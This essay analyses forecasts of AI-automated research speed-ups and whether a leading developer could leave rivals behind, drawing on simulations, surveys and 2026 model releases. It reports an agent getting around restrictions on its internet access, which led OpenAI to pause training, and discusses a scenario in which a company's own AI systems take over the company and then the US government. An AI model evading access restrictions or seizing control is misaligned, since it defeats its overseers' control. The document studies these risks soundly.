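Davidson and Houlden estimated the initial speed-up in several ways. They asked five AI researchers how much such an automated workforce would speed up AI progress as a whole. The answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. Software supplies only half of progress, so this corresponds to about 10 times for software. When the researchers estimated separate sources of speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the result for software was 28 times. The equation gives 15 times, the product of 30^0.3 (2.8) for having 30 times as many researchers and 30^0.5 (5.5) for thinking 30 times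 as fast. Faster thinking contributes more because it doesn't lead researchers to duplicate one another's work. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8 because earlier AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements.

For *r*, they began with a measured value of 1.4 for image recognition. They doubled it because a more efficient training method can produce a more capable model, which they think is worth more than extra copies of the old one. They then raised it to about 4 to account for post-training. Finally, they reduced it to 3 because experimental compute would no longer grow, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer look for methods suited to ever larger computers, and to 1.2 because improvements would be harder to find by 2030. Without the doubling, the result would be well below 1.

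To estimate the ceiling, Davidson and Houlden quantify Forethought's comparison with the human brain. They assume that training the first AI able to automate research takes 10²⁸ operations and that a person's lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴. This is a 10,000-fold gap, which they widen to a range of 100-fold to a millionfold. They then estimate that AI could surpass the brain by a further 10⁴- to 10¹⁰-fold with better data and learning methods. For example, a person sees very little data relative to the number of connections in the brain, and much of that data is irrelevant to AI research. Because effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, they treat each factor of ten as a year of AI progress.

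With the median inputs, the simulation starts with an eightfold speed-up, which cuts the time software takes to double from the recent three months to about 11 days. The next doubling takes 3% less time. After about 15 doublings, *r* falls below 1 and progress starts to slow. Progress is fastest nearly five months after full automation, when software doubles about every nine days. The first year contains roughly 35 doublings, equal to a little over four years of AI progress at the recent rate.

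Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times, drawing the inputs at random from their ranges. AI made more than three years of progress in one year in about 60% of runs, and more than ten years in about 20%. These are years of total AI progress at the past rate, which came from both better software and growth in compute. If compute stops growing, software has to make six years of its usual progress in one year to match three years of total progress. Davidson and Houlden conclude that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as in the past and might be more than 10 times as fast, but that 30 times would need a major change in how AI works.

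They also tried a version in which part of each software gain goes into shortening training runs, and the results hardly changed. In another version, where AI gradually speeds up research before fully automating it, the chance of fitting ten years of progress into one rose to 32%. They think this was probably because they also raised *r* and the ceiling to reflect the earlier starting point. METR criticised Anthropic's risk report for overlooking acceleration before full automation.

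### How much the inputs determine

In the online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that the simulation is much more elaborate than its inputs justify. For instance, Davidson and Houlden guess that fundamental improvements to the brain's learning method could make learning 3 to 30 times as efficient. The reader asked why the figure could not be 300, or 3 million. Physical limits barely constrain the figure, and the paper offers little else to rule out larger values.

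Davidson agreed that this estimate was especially poorly grounded and that the true uncertainty about the ceiling was much wider than the simulation allowed. A wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions. He defended the simulation on the grounds that it makes its assumptions explicit and lets others replace them. He thought the evidence did constrain the result somewhat. Ten years of progress would require roughly a ten-billion-fold gain in efficiency, more than many technologies have achieved, and *r* might well fall below 1 along the way.

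The objection is right about the ceiling, but the 60% figure depends more on the initial speed-up. If progress continued at a constant pace for a year after full automation, fitting three years of progress into that year would require software research to go six times as fast. Davidson and Houlden draw the initial speed-up from a range of 2 to 32, with each doubling equally likely, so it exceeds 6 in 60% of draws. It exceeds 20, the speed-up needed to fit ten years of progress into one, in 17%. The full simulation gives similar figures, 57% and 18%, because over one year the acceleration in some runs nearly cancels out the slowdown in others.

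The main results therefore come close to restating one judgement, which rests on a few researchers' guesses and an assumption about experimental compute. The paper's equation sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at 1. If it were 0.5, with equal weights on the two, extra labour could at most double research effort, and the initial speed-up would be below 2, the bottom of the range. The simulation also assumes that nobody pauses the work to understand a new model or check that it is safe. But it holds compute fixed throughout the explosion, and a company that kept adding chips would progress faster.

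### Other forecasts

*AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, instead estimates how long human researchers would need to develop superhuman AI without AI's help, and then how much AI would shorten that time. If a step would take people ten years and AI makes research ten times as fast on average, the step takes one year. This method relies less on past returns to research, but it still requires estimating how long people would take to build systems that nobody has built.

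According to Davidson and Houlden, the *AI 2027* forecast estimates that software progress would be 5 times as fast with a "superhuman coder", which matches the best people at programming but not at choosing research directions. With a superhuman AI researcher, it would be 417 times as fast. The forecast accounts for limited compute by estimating how much AI could save through smaller experiments, better priorities and less waste. Researchers interviewed for the project thought a tenfold cut in their compute would slow them down by only 40%. The 417-fold figure is hard to compare with Davidson and Houlden's, because it assumes more capable AI than their definition of full automation requires. By their rough calculation, their model gives a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the median *AI 2027* scenario.

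In the project's update for the first quarter of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead moved their expected date for automated coding earlier. Coding agents had improved faster than they expected over the previous three to five months. Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an AI would need to automate coding from three years to one. If the horizon doubles every four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months. It is little evidence of how fast research would go once coding is automated.

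In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that hundreds of millions of AI systems could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, raising efficiency more than 100,000-fold. If that took a full year, efficiency would double about every three weeks. By Davidson and Houlden's accounting, a decade of algorithmic progress with compute fixed equals about five years of overall AI progress, which puts the forecast between their two thresholds.

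In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record on general forecasting questions) how likely it was that the growth rate of effective compute would triple. This meant that in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the same factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018. For example, if it had grown tenfold a year in those six years, it would have to grow a millionfold in two. The experts gave this a median chance of 20%, and the superforecasters 8%.

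Davidson and Houlden's 60% is compatible with these figures because it assumes that full automation has already happened and sets no deadline. When METR asked the forecasters to suppose that AI outperformed people on open-ended research projects lasting a month, the medians moved to 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. The experts thought a tripling more likely than not if a panel of their peers agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters were much more sceptical. Both groups expected any sharp acceleration to come mainly from post-training improvements, not from faster growth in physical compute.

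METR treats the results as only suggestive, because the sample was small and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The experts were also not representative of AI researchers, and only one of the eight had a doctorate in computer science. They answered in 2025, before much of the recent progress in coding agents. A tripling counts only if its two-year period ends before 2029, so the period has to begin by the start of 2027, which is now close.

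Other recent forecasts estimate when AI could do the research itself. According to Exame, a September 2026 paper by more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, describes tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Cunningham and colleagues cite a May 2026 forecast by Clark, who gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. Neither date implies a particular speed of progress. Respondents to METR's survey put the chance of a tripling at about one in five even if AI could complete month-long projects, though the deadline affected that answer.

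### Extrapolating from the world economy

In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), Hanson uses the history of sudden accelerations in human economic growth to forecast a world economy that doubles every few months or faster, without relying on assumptions about how AI research works. By his estimates, the economy doubled about every quarter of a million years among hunter-gatherers, about every 900 years after farming spread, and about every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution. Growth became roughly 250 times as fast with the move to farming and 60 times as fast again with the move to industry.

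If another transition multiplied the growth rate by a similar amount, the doubling time would fall to between three weeks and three months. Hanson considers machine intelligence the most likely cause of such a transition. His method doesn't require guesses about *r* or the value of an automated researcher, and it shows that enormous changes in the pace of growth have happened before.

Two transitions are a very small sample, and the figures for early economies are rough reconstructions. The pattern does not show that a third transition will happen, or that it would be of similar size. Hanson's figure also describes the output of the whole world economy, including buildings and machines that people or robots have to make, while algorithmic efficiency can double without any new factories. An economy that doubled every month would be a far greater change than a monthly doubling in efficiency,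 so the figure is a poor guide to how fast a leading developer's research could move.

| Source | Quantity | Estimated speed | Condition | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Value of a technical worker's output | 1.4–2× | AI tools of early 2026 | Self-reports from 349 workers |
| Anthropic | Research staff's output | About 4× | Use of Mythos Preview | Self-reports from 130 employees |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI progress over one year | More than 3× (about 60% likely); more than 10× (about 20%) | Full automation on fixed compute | Simulation with partly guessed inputs |
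| *AI 2027* | Software progress | 5×; 417× | Superhuman coder; superhuman AI researcher | Interviews and estimates of separate gains |
| Situational Awareness | Algorithmic progress | At least 10× | Hundreds of millions of AI researchers | Argument from past progress |
| METR pilot survey | Growth rate of effective compute | At least 3× (experts 20% likely, superforecasters 8%) | Any two-year period before 2029 | Forecasts by 18 people |
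| Hanson | World economic output | Doubles every three weeks to three months | A new transition like the last two | Extrapolation from economic history |

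## Whether a faster leader would leave its rivals behind

The estimates of future speed each describe one developer. To see what they imply for a rival, let a follower travel the same path as the leader τ months later, so that it also speeds up when it gets to the point where the leader did. The number of doublings between them is then the number the leader has made in the last τ months. If the leader's doubling time at time *s* is *D*(*s*), this number is

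$$\log_2\frac{A_L(t)}{A_F(t)} = \int_{t-\tau}^{t}\frac{ds}{D(s)}$$

If the doubling time is constant, the right-hand side is τ/*D*. As the doubling time shrinks, more doublings fit into the same few months and the gap widens, even though the follower is also accelerating and its lag in months never grows.

If no doubling can take less than some shortest time *D*ₘᵢₙ, at most τ/*D*ₘᵢₙ doublings fit into the lag. The leader is then never ahead by more than a factor of

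$$2^{\tau/D_{\min}}$$

With a four-month lag, the maximum gap is a factor of 16 if the shortest possible doubling takes a month, and 256 if it takes half a month. Ord expects a minimum generation time to limit growth to a fast but steady exponential, and the gap would stay at its maximum for as long as that lasted. A ceiling on capability eventually closes the gap, because the leader stops at the ceiling and the follower reaches it τ months later.

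The median case in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, which starts with an eightfold speed-up, includes both an acceleration and a ceiling. Adding a follower with equal compute, on the same path four months later, gives these gaps:

| Months since the leader automated its research | Doublings between leader and follower | Leader ahead by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 6.4 | about 90 |
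| 4 | 12.5 | about 6,000 |
| 6 | 13.8 | about 14,000 |
| 12 | 9.7 | about 800 |
| 18 | 4.4 | about 20 |
| 24 | 2.4 | about 5 |

The leader is more than 1,000 times ahead for about eight months, which gives it that long to turn its software into a more lasting advantage.

The largest gap in the table, a factor of 14,000, is less overwhelming than it sounds. At the recent pace, a year of AI progress, including the growth in compute, is worth about eight doublings of software, so the gap equals about 21 months of progress. The follower is four months behind on the calendar, but it is as far behind in capability as a company 21 months behind would be today.

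The gap closes only if both developers have the same ceiling. Ord points out that an explosion might stall early because of limitations in the AI that started it, so two explosions could end at different levels. A leader with better training data or more chips might also level off higher than its follower and so keep part of its lead.

Ord thinks self-improving AI makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. He adds that many of the dangers he describes don't require an explosion, because a constant tenfold speed-up would already bring a decade of progress every year. Cunningham and colleagues similarly expect that small differences in technical skill between developers could become large differences in capability and power. They ask the reader to imagine Anthropic or the US government with AI vastly superior to anyone else's. But neither paper includes a second developer in its equations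 or estimates how quickly one could copy the first. Their conclusions about rivals hold if rivals' lag behind the leader stays roughly the same.

### From a modest lead to dominance

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, now a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, argued that a single project could gain the ability to dominate the world, whether or not it chose to use it, without a sudden explosion in AI progress. He put the chance of this at 30% or more if AI turned out like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. His retraction concerns only one premise, and the others are still worth examining.

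Kokotajlo claims that a 30-year lead in technology has often been enough to defeat the rest of the world. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, once navies had iron-hulled steamships. He guesses that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the entire world of 1910. The thought experiment leaves out Germany's reliance on fuel, parts and foreign trade that the world of 1910 could not have supplied. A company with brilliant AI and ordinary factories might have a similar problem.

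The necessary lead would shrink from 30 years to between 0.3 and 3 only if the things that confer power sped up together. Algorithms can improve much faster than anyone can build drones or power stations, and when they do, a year's lead in algorithms is worth less than this calculation suggests.

In response to a common objection, Kokotajlo uses a simple model to argue that a project can get ahead of its rivals without innovating faster than all of them combined. Each project in the model publishes some ideas and hoards others. Suppose 1,000 ideas are public, the leader hoards 100 and each of nine rivals hoards 60. The leader can use 1,100 ideas, while each rival can use only 1,060 because the rivals don't share their hoards. The leader is therefore ahead of every rival, even though the rivals together have discovered 540 private ideas to its 100.

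A coalition would also matter in the model, because each of the nine rivals could use 1,540 ideas if they pooled their hoards. Kokotajlo replies that pooling AI research would be harder than organising a trade embargo, because the research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He adds that a successful coalition could itself become the dominant project. His first point looks weaker now that compute matters so much at the frontier, because a government can withhold chips much more easily than it can get rival laboratories to share their methods.

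To stay ahead, the leader also has to keep its discoveries secret. Kokotajlo expects leaks and successful spying to become only a little more frequent. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thinks secrets leak far more from a whole economy than from one company. The Soviet case is weak evidence about stolen model weights, because a thief with the necessary chips can run them without building anything like a plutonium plant.

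Finally, the leader must be able to do without customers, because selling a product helps others to copy it. In 2019 DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year of its parent company's money, and Kokotajlo expected leading companies to "go quiet" in the same way. Investors still pay for much of what AI companies spend, as Cunningham and colleagues note, but the companies have not gone quiet. The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala counted 44 major models released by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in 2026 by 18 November, including 12 in the previous six weeks (*एआई की रेस हुई तेज*, 2026).

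In Kokotajlo's scenario, leaks and sales reduce a one-year lead to six months, which he likens to 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. If technology advances 10 to 100 times as fast as it did then, six months corresponds to only 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead meets his 30-year standard only if technology advances at least 60 times as fast. A four-month lead would require 90 times the speed, and at ten times the speed the leader would need a three-year lead.

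Kokotajlo gave up the premise that the lead in time would last. In the discussion of *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, a reader asked whether dominance might depend instead on the lead in ideas, which can grow while the lead in time shrinks. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and called his own model "a bit janky". If dominance depends on how much better the leader's technology is today, his mistake weakens the argument less than his retraction suggests, but the argument then needs an estimate of how much better is enough, which he doesn't have.

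The review also narrows the dispute with Christiano, who accepts that a major nation could pull ahead technologically and win a war but doubts that a company could. Kokotajlo has in mind a company that uses advanced AI to gain control of the American government through lobbying and activism, rather than by fighting the United States, probably after its own AI systems have taken over the company. A lead too small to win a war might be large enough for that, which is one reason no single efficiency ratio can serve as the threshold for dominance.

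### Reasons for the lag to lengthen

A leader that feels safe has less need to release its best model. Competition now pushes companies to sell new models soon after testing them, because a rival may overtake them within weeks. If one company's AI researchers put it clearly ahead, it could keep its best systems for its own research. Rivals would then have no outputs to distil and no product to study, would hear less gossip, and might not know that a particular result was possible. The company could also sell only finished services, such as an agent that writes reports, which reveal less than direct access to the underlying model.

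Unequal compute becomes more important as AI takes over research. A company with a tenth of its rival's chips can still hire excellent people, but once AI systems do the research, its workforce is limited by its chips. Epoch AI expects this to widen the gap between companies with much and little compute even if the ratio of their compute never changes. In the equation for fully automated research, the pace is proportional to *K*^λ, where *K* is the chip stock. With λ at 0.5, a tenth of the chips makes research about a third as fast:

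$$10^{-0.5} \approx 0.32$$

Suppose such a follower starts four months behind and copies nothing. It needs 38 months to cover the ground the leader covers in 12, so its lag grows from 4 months to 30. The assumption of a shared path fails completely in this case. The follower would have to copy most of the leader's advances just to stop the lag from growing.

Epoch AI doubts that copying offsets a tenfold difference in compute, partly because the leaders also copy their rivals. They read open publications, hire from smaller companies and can study any model whose weights are public. Epoch AI also thinks the gap between American and Chinese developers is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, given American export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production.

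The number of advances could also make it harder for a follower to keep up. A follower has to find out about each one and get it to work with its own software, and a change that helps the leader may not help a follower that lacks a dozen earlier ones. But the follower can skip methods that the leader has already replaced and copy the latest complete recipe, if it can get hold of it.

The review also points out that a company known to be ahead can more easily attract talent and investment, may gain more data from its users, and can lobby for rules that make it harder for others to enter the market.

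### Reasons for the lag to shorten

Followers will have AI researchers too, and copying takes much less effort than invention, as in the NanoGPT contest. An agent that knows what result to look for can try many versions of a method and stop when one works. A follower may be able to rent the leader's public model for this, in which case the leader's progress would directly speed up the copying.

But the lag would have to shrink eightfold, from four months to about 15 days, to keep the gap at its present size while research goes eight times as fast. That would be impossible today because a follower needs perhaps three months to train its own model. Training time would be less of an obstacle in a fast explosion, because a leader whose efficiency doubles every nine days can't be taking three months for each round of training. A follower with enough chips could use whatever shortcut the leader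 had found.

The shortest possible lag is then roughly one generation time. If the follower learns of an advance immediately but needs one full round to use it, the leader gains another round's improvement in the meantime. The follower would be behind by a factor of 2 if each round doubles efficiency, and by a factor of 30 if each round raises it 30-fold. Even with ideal copying, a follower stays close only if each round's improvement is small.

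A rival could close most of the gap at once by stealing the leader's weights. In the worked case, a rival that stole the model six months after automation would gain about 14 doublings. It would also gain an AI researcher as good as the leader's, which could help it work out some of the methods it lacked. Its own chips would still limit its progress. The faster the leader moves, the more there is to steal, so attackers and defenders would both have reason to try harder.

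Distillation is easier to stop. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026, and that companies now obscure their models' reasoning, which makes the outputs less useful for training. According to The Information, DeepSeek is already struggling with this.

When research is fast, developers with similar amounts of compute would probably match one another's advances sooner, because each would have capable agents and enough chips to use what it learned. Secrecy could prevent this, since agents can't copy a method if they have no hint that it exists. Developers with much less compute would probably fall further behind.

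### Public models in 2025 and 2026

AI companies handed much more of their research to AI during this period. If that had begun to separate developers, the gap in capability should have grown. The lag in months would not show the change, because it stays the same when a leader and follower speed up along the same path.

The gap for open-weight models on Epoch AI's index rose only from 7 points to 8 between October 2025 and early 2026. That is about what we should expect if AI had not yet sped up overall progress much. If research had become 30% faster and the lag in time had stayed the same, an 8-point gap would have grown to just over 10 points, an increase that is hard to distinguish from the ordinary jumps between releases.

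Measures of the gap from later in 2026 disagree. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was no worse than the three-month average of a year earlier. A week before, Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese models had been three to six months behind in September and might fall nine months behind. It reported scores on the Artificial Analysis index of 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

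That is a gap of 18 points. In the summer, GLM-5.2 was 9 points behind the best model on the same index. Part of the increase is because the index has since added tests on which Chinese models do slightly worse, including one that tracks how often a model makes things up.

Even if the gap has grown, faster AI research at the leading companies may not be the cause. The US government tightened its rules on renting chips in Asian data centres to Chinese companies, and Z.ai reportedly postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. These restrictions would widen the gap whether or not AI was speeding up research.

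A gap in scores can also matter less to customers than it seems. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that brought Anthropic its revenue, whereas almost nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for valuable work.

Public leads among the largest American companies were still short-lived in November 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates the release of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 to 9 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 10 November and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 overtook Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index, but in Anthropic's own results the Google model led by 53.9% to 51.4% on a test of automated work.

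### Pauses and withheld models

When a leader pauses and its rivals don't, its lead shrinks by the length of the pause. How much of its capability advantage it loses depends on how fast everyone is progressing. If efficiency doubles every three months, a two-week pause reduces the leader's advantage by a factor of 1.1. If efficiency doubles every nine days, the same pause reduces it by a factor of nearly 3. A leader would therefore lose the most by pausing during an explosion, when it might have the strongest safety reasons to pause. Followers that depend heavily on copying would gain less from the pause, because they would soon run out of new things to copy.

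OpenAI paused training several times in 2026. *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company's own account, describes a two-week halt in part of its training and a delay to its largest planned run until 28 August. After an agent got around restrictions on its internet access on 20 September, OpenAI also paused other training of its most capable models and stopped them from using tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). When a company relies on AI agents for research, stopping them from using tools reduces the research they can do, in addition to delaying the next model. OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

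These interruptions did not put OpenAI's public releases far behind. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months after the September pause and eight days after Fable 5.2. But this is a poor test of how far a pause sets a developer back, because Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it too had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. If two leaders pause for similar periods, the gap between them hardly changes, and both lose ground only to developers that carry on.

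A company that withholds a model, unlike one that pauses, can keep using the model for research while rivals can't learn from its outputs. The company's lead is then larger than it looks from outside. How much a restriction slows the spread of knowledge also depends on what the company restricts. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has verified, but TecAdmin reports that it is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2, with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Rivals can still study Fable 5.2's programming ability and try to distil it. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser, to approved security customers. That restriction protects a lead in hacking more than a lead in AI research.

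All these comparisons use models that outsiders have seen. A company can finish a model and hold it until a rival releases one, so three releases within ten days don't show that the three companies finished within ten days of each other. GPT-6.1 Astra existed inside OpenAI while the public rankings didn't include it. To measure the internal lag, outsiders would need to know when each company's staff first used each model. They can sometimes work this out, as with Mythos Preview, for which Anthropic published test results only about a month after it began using the model internally.
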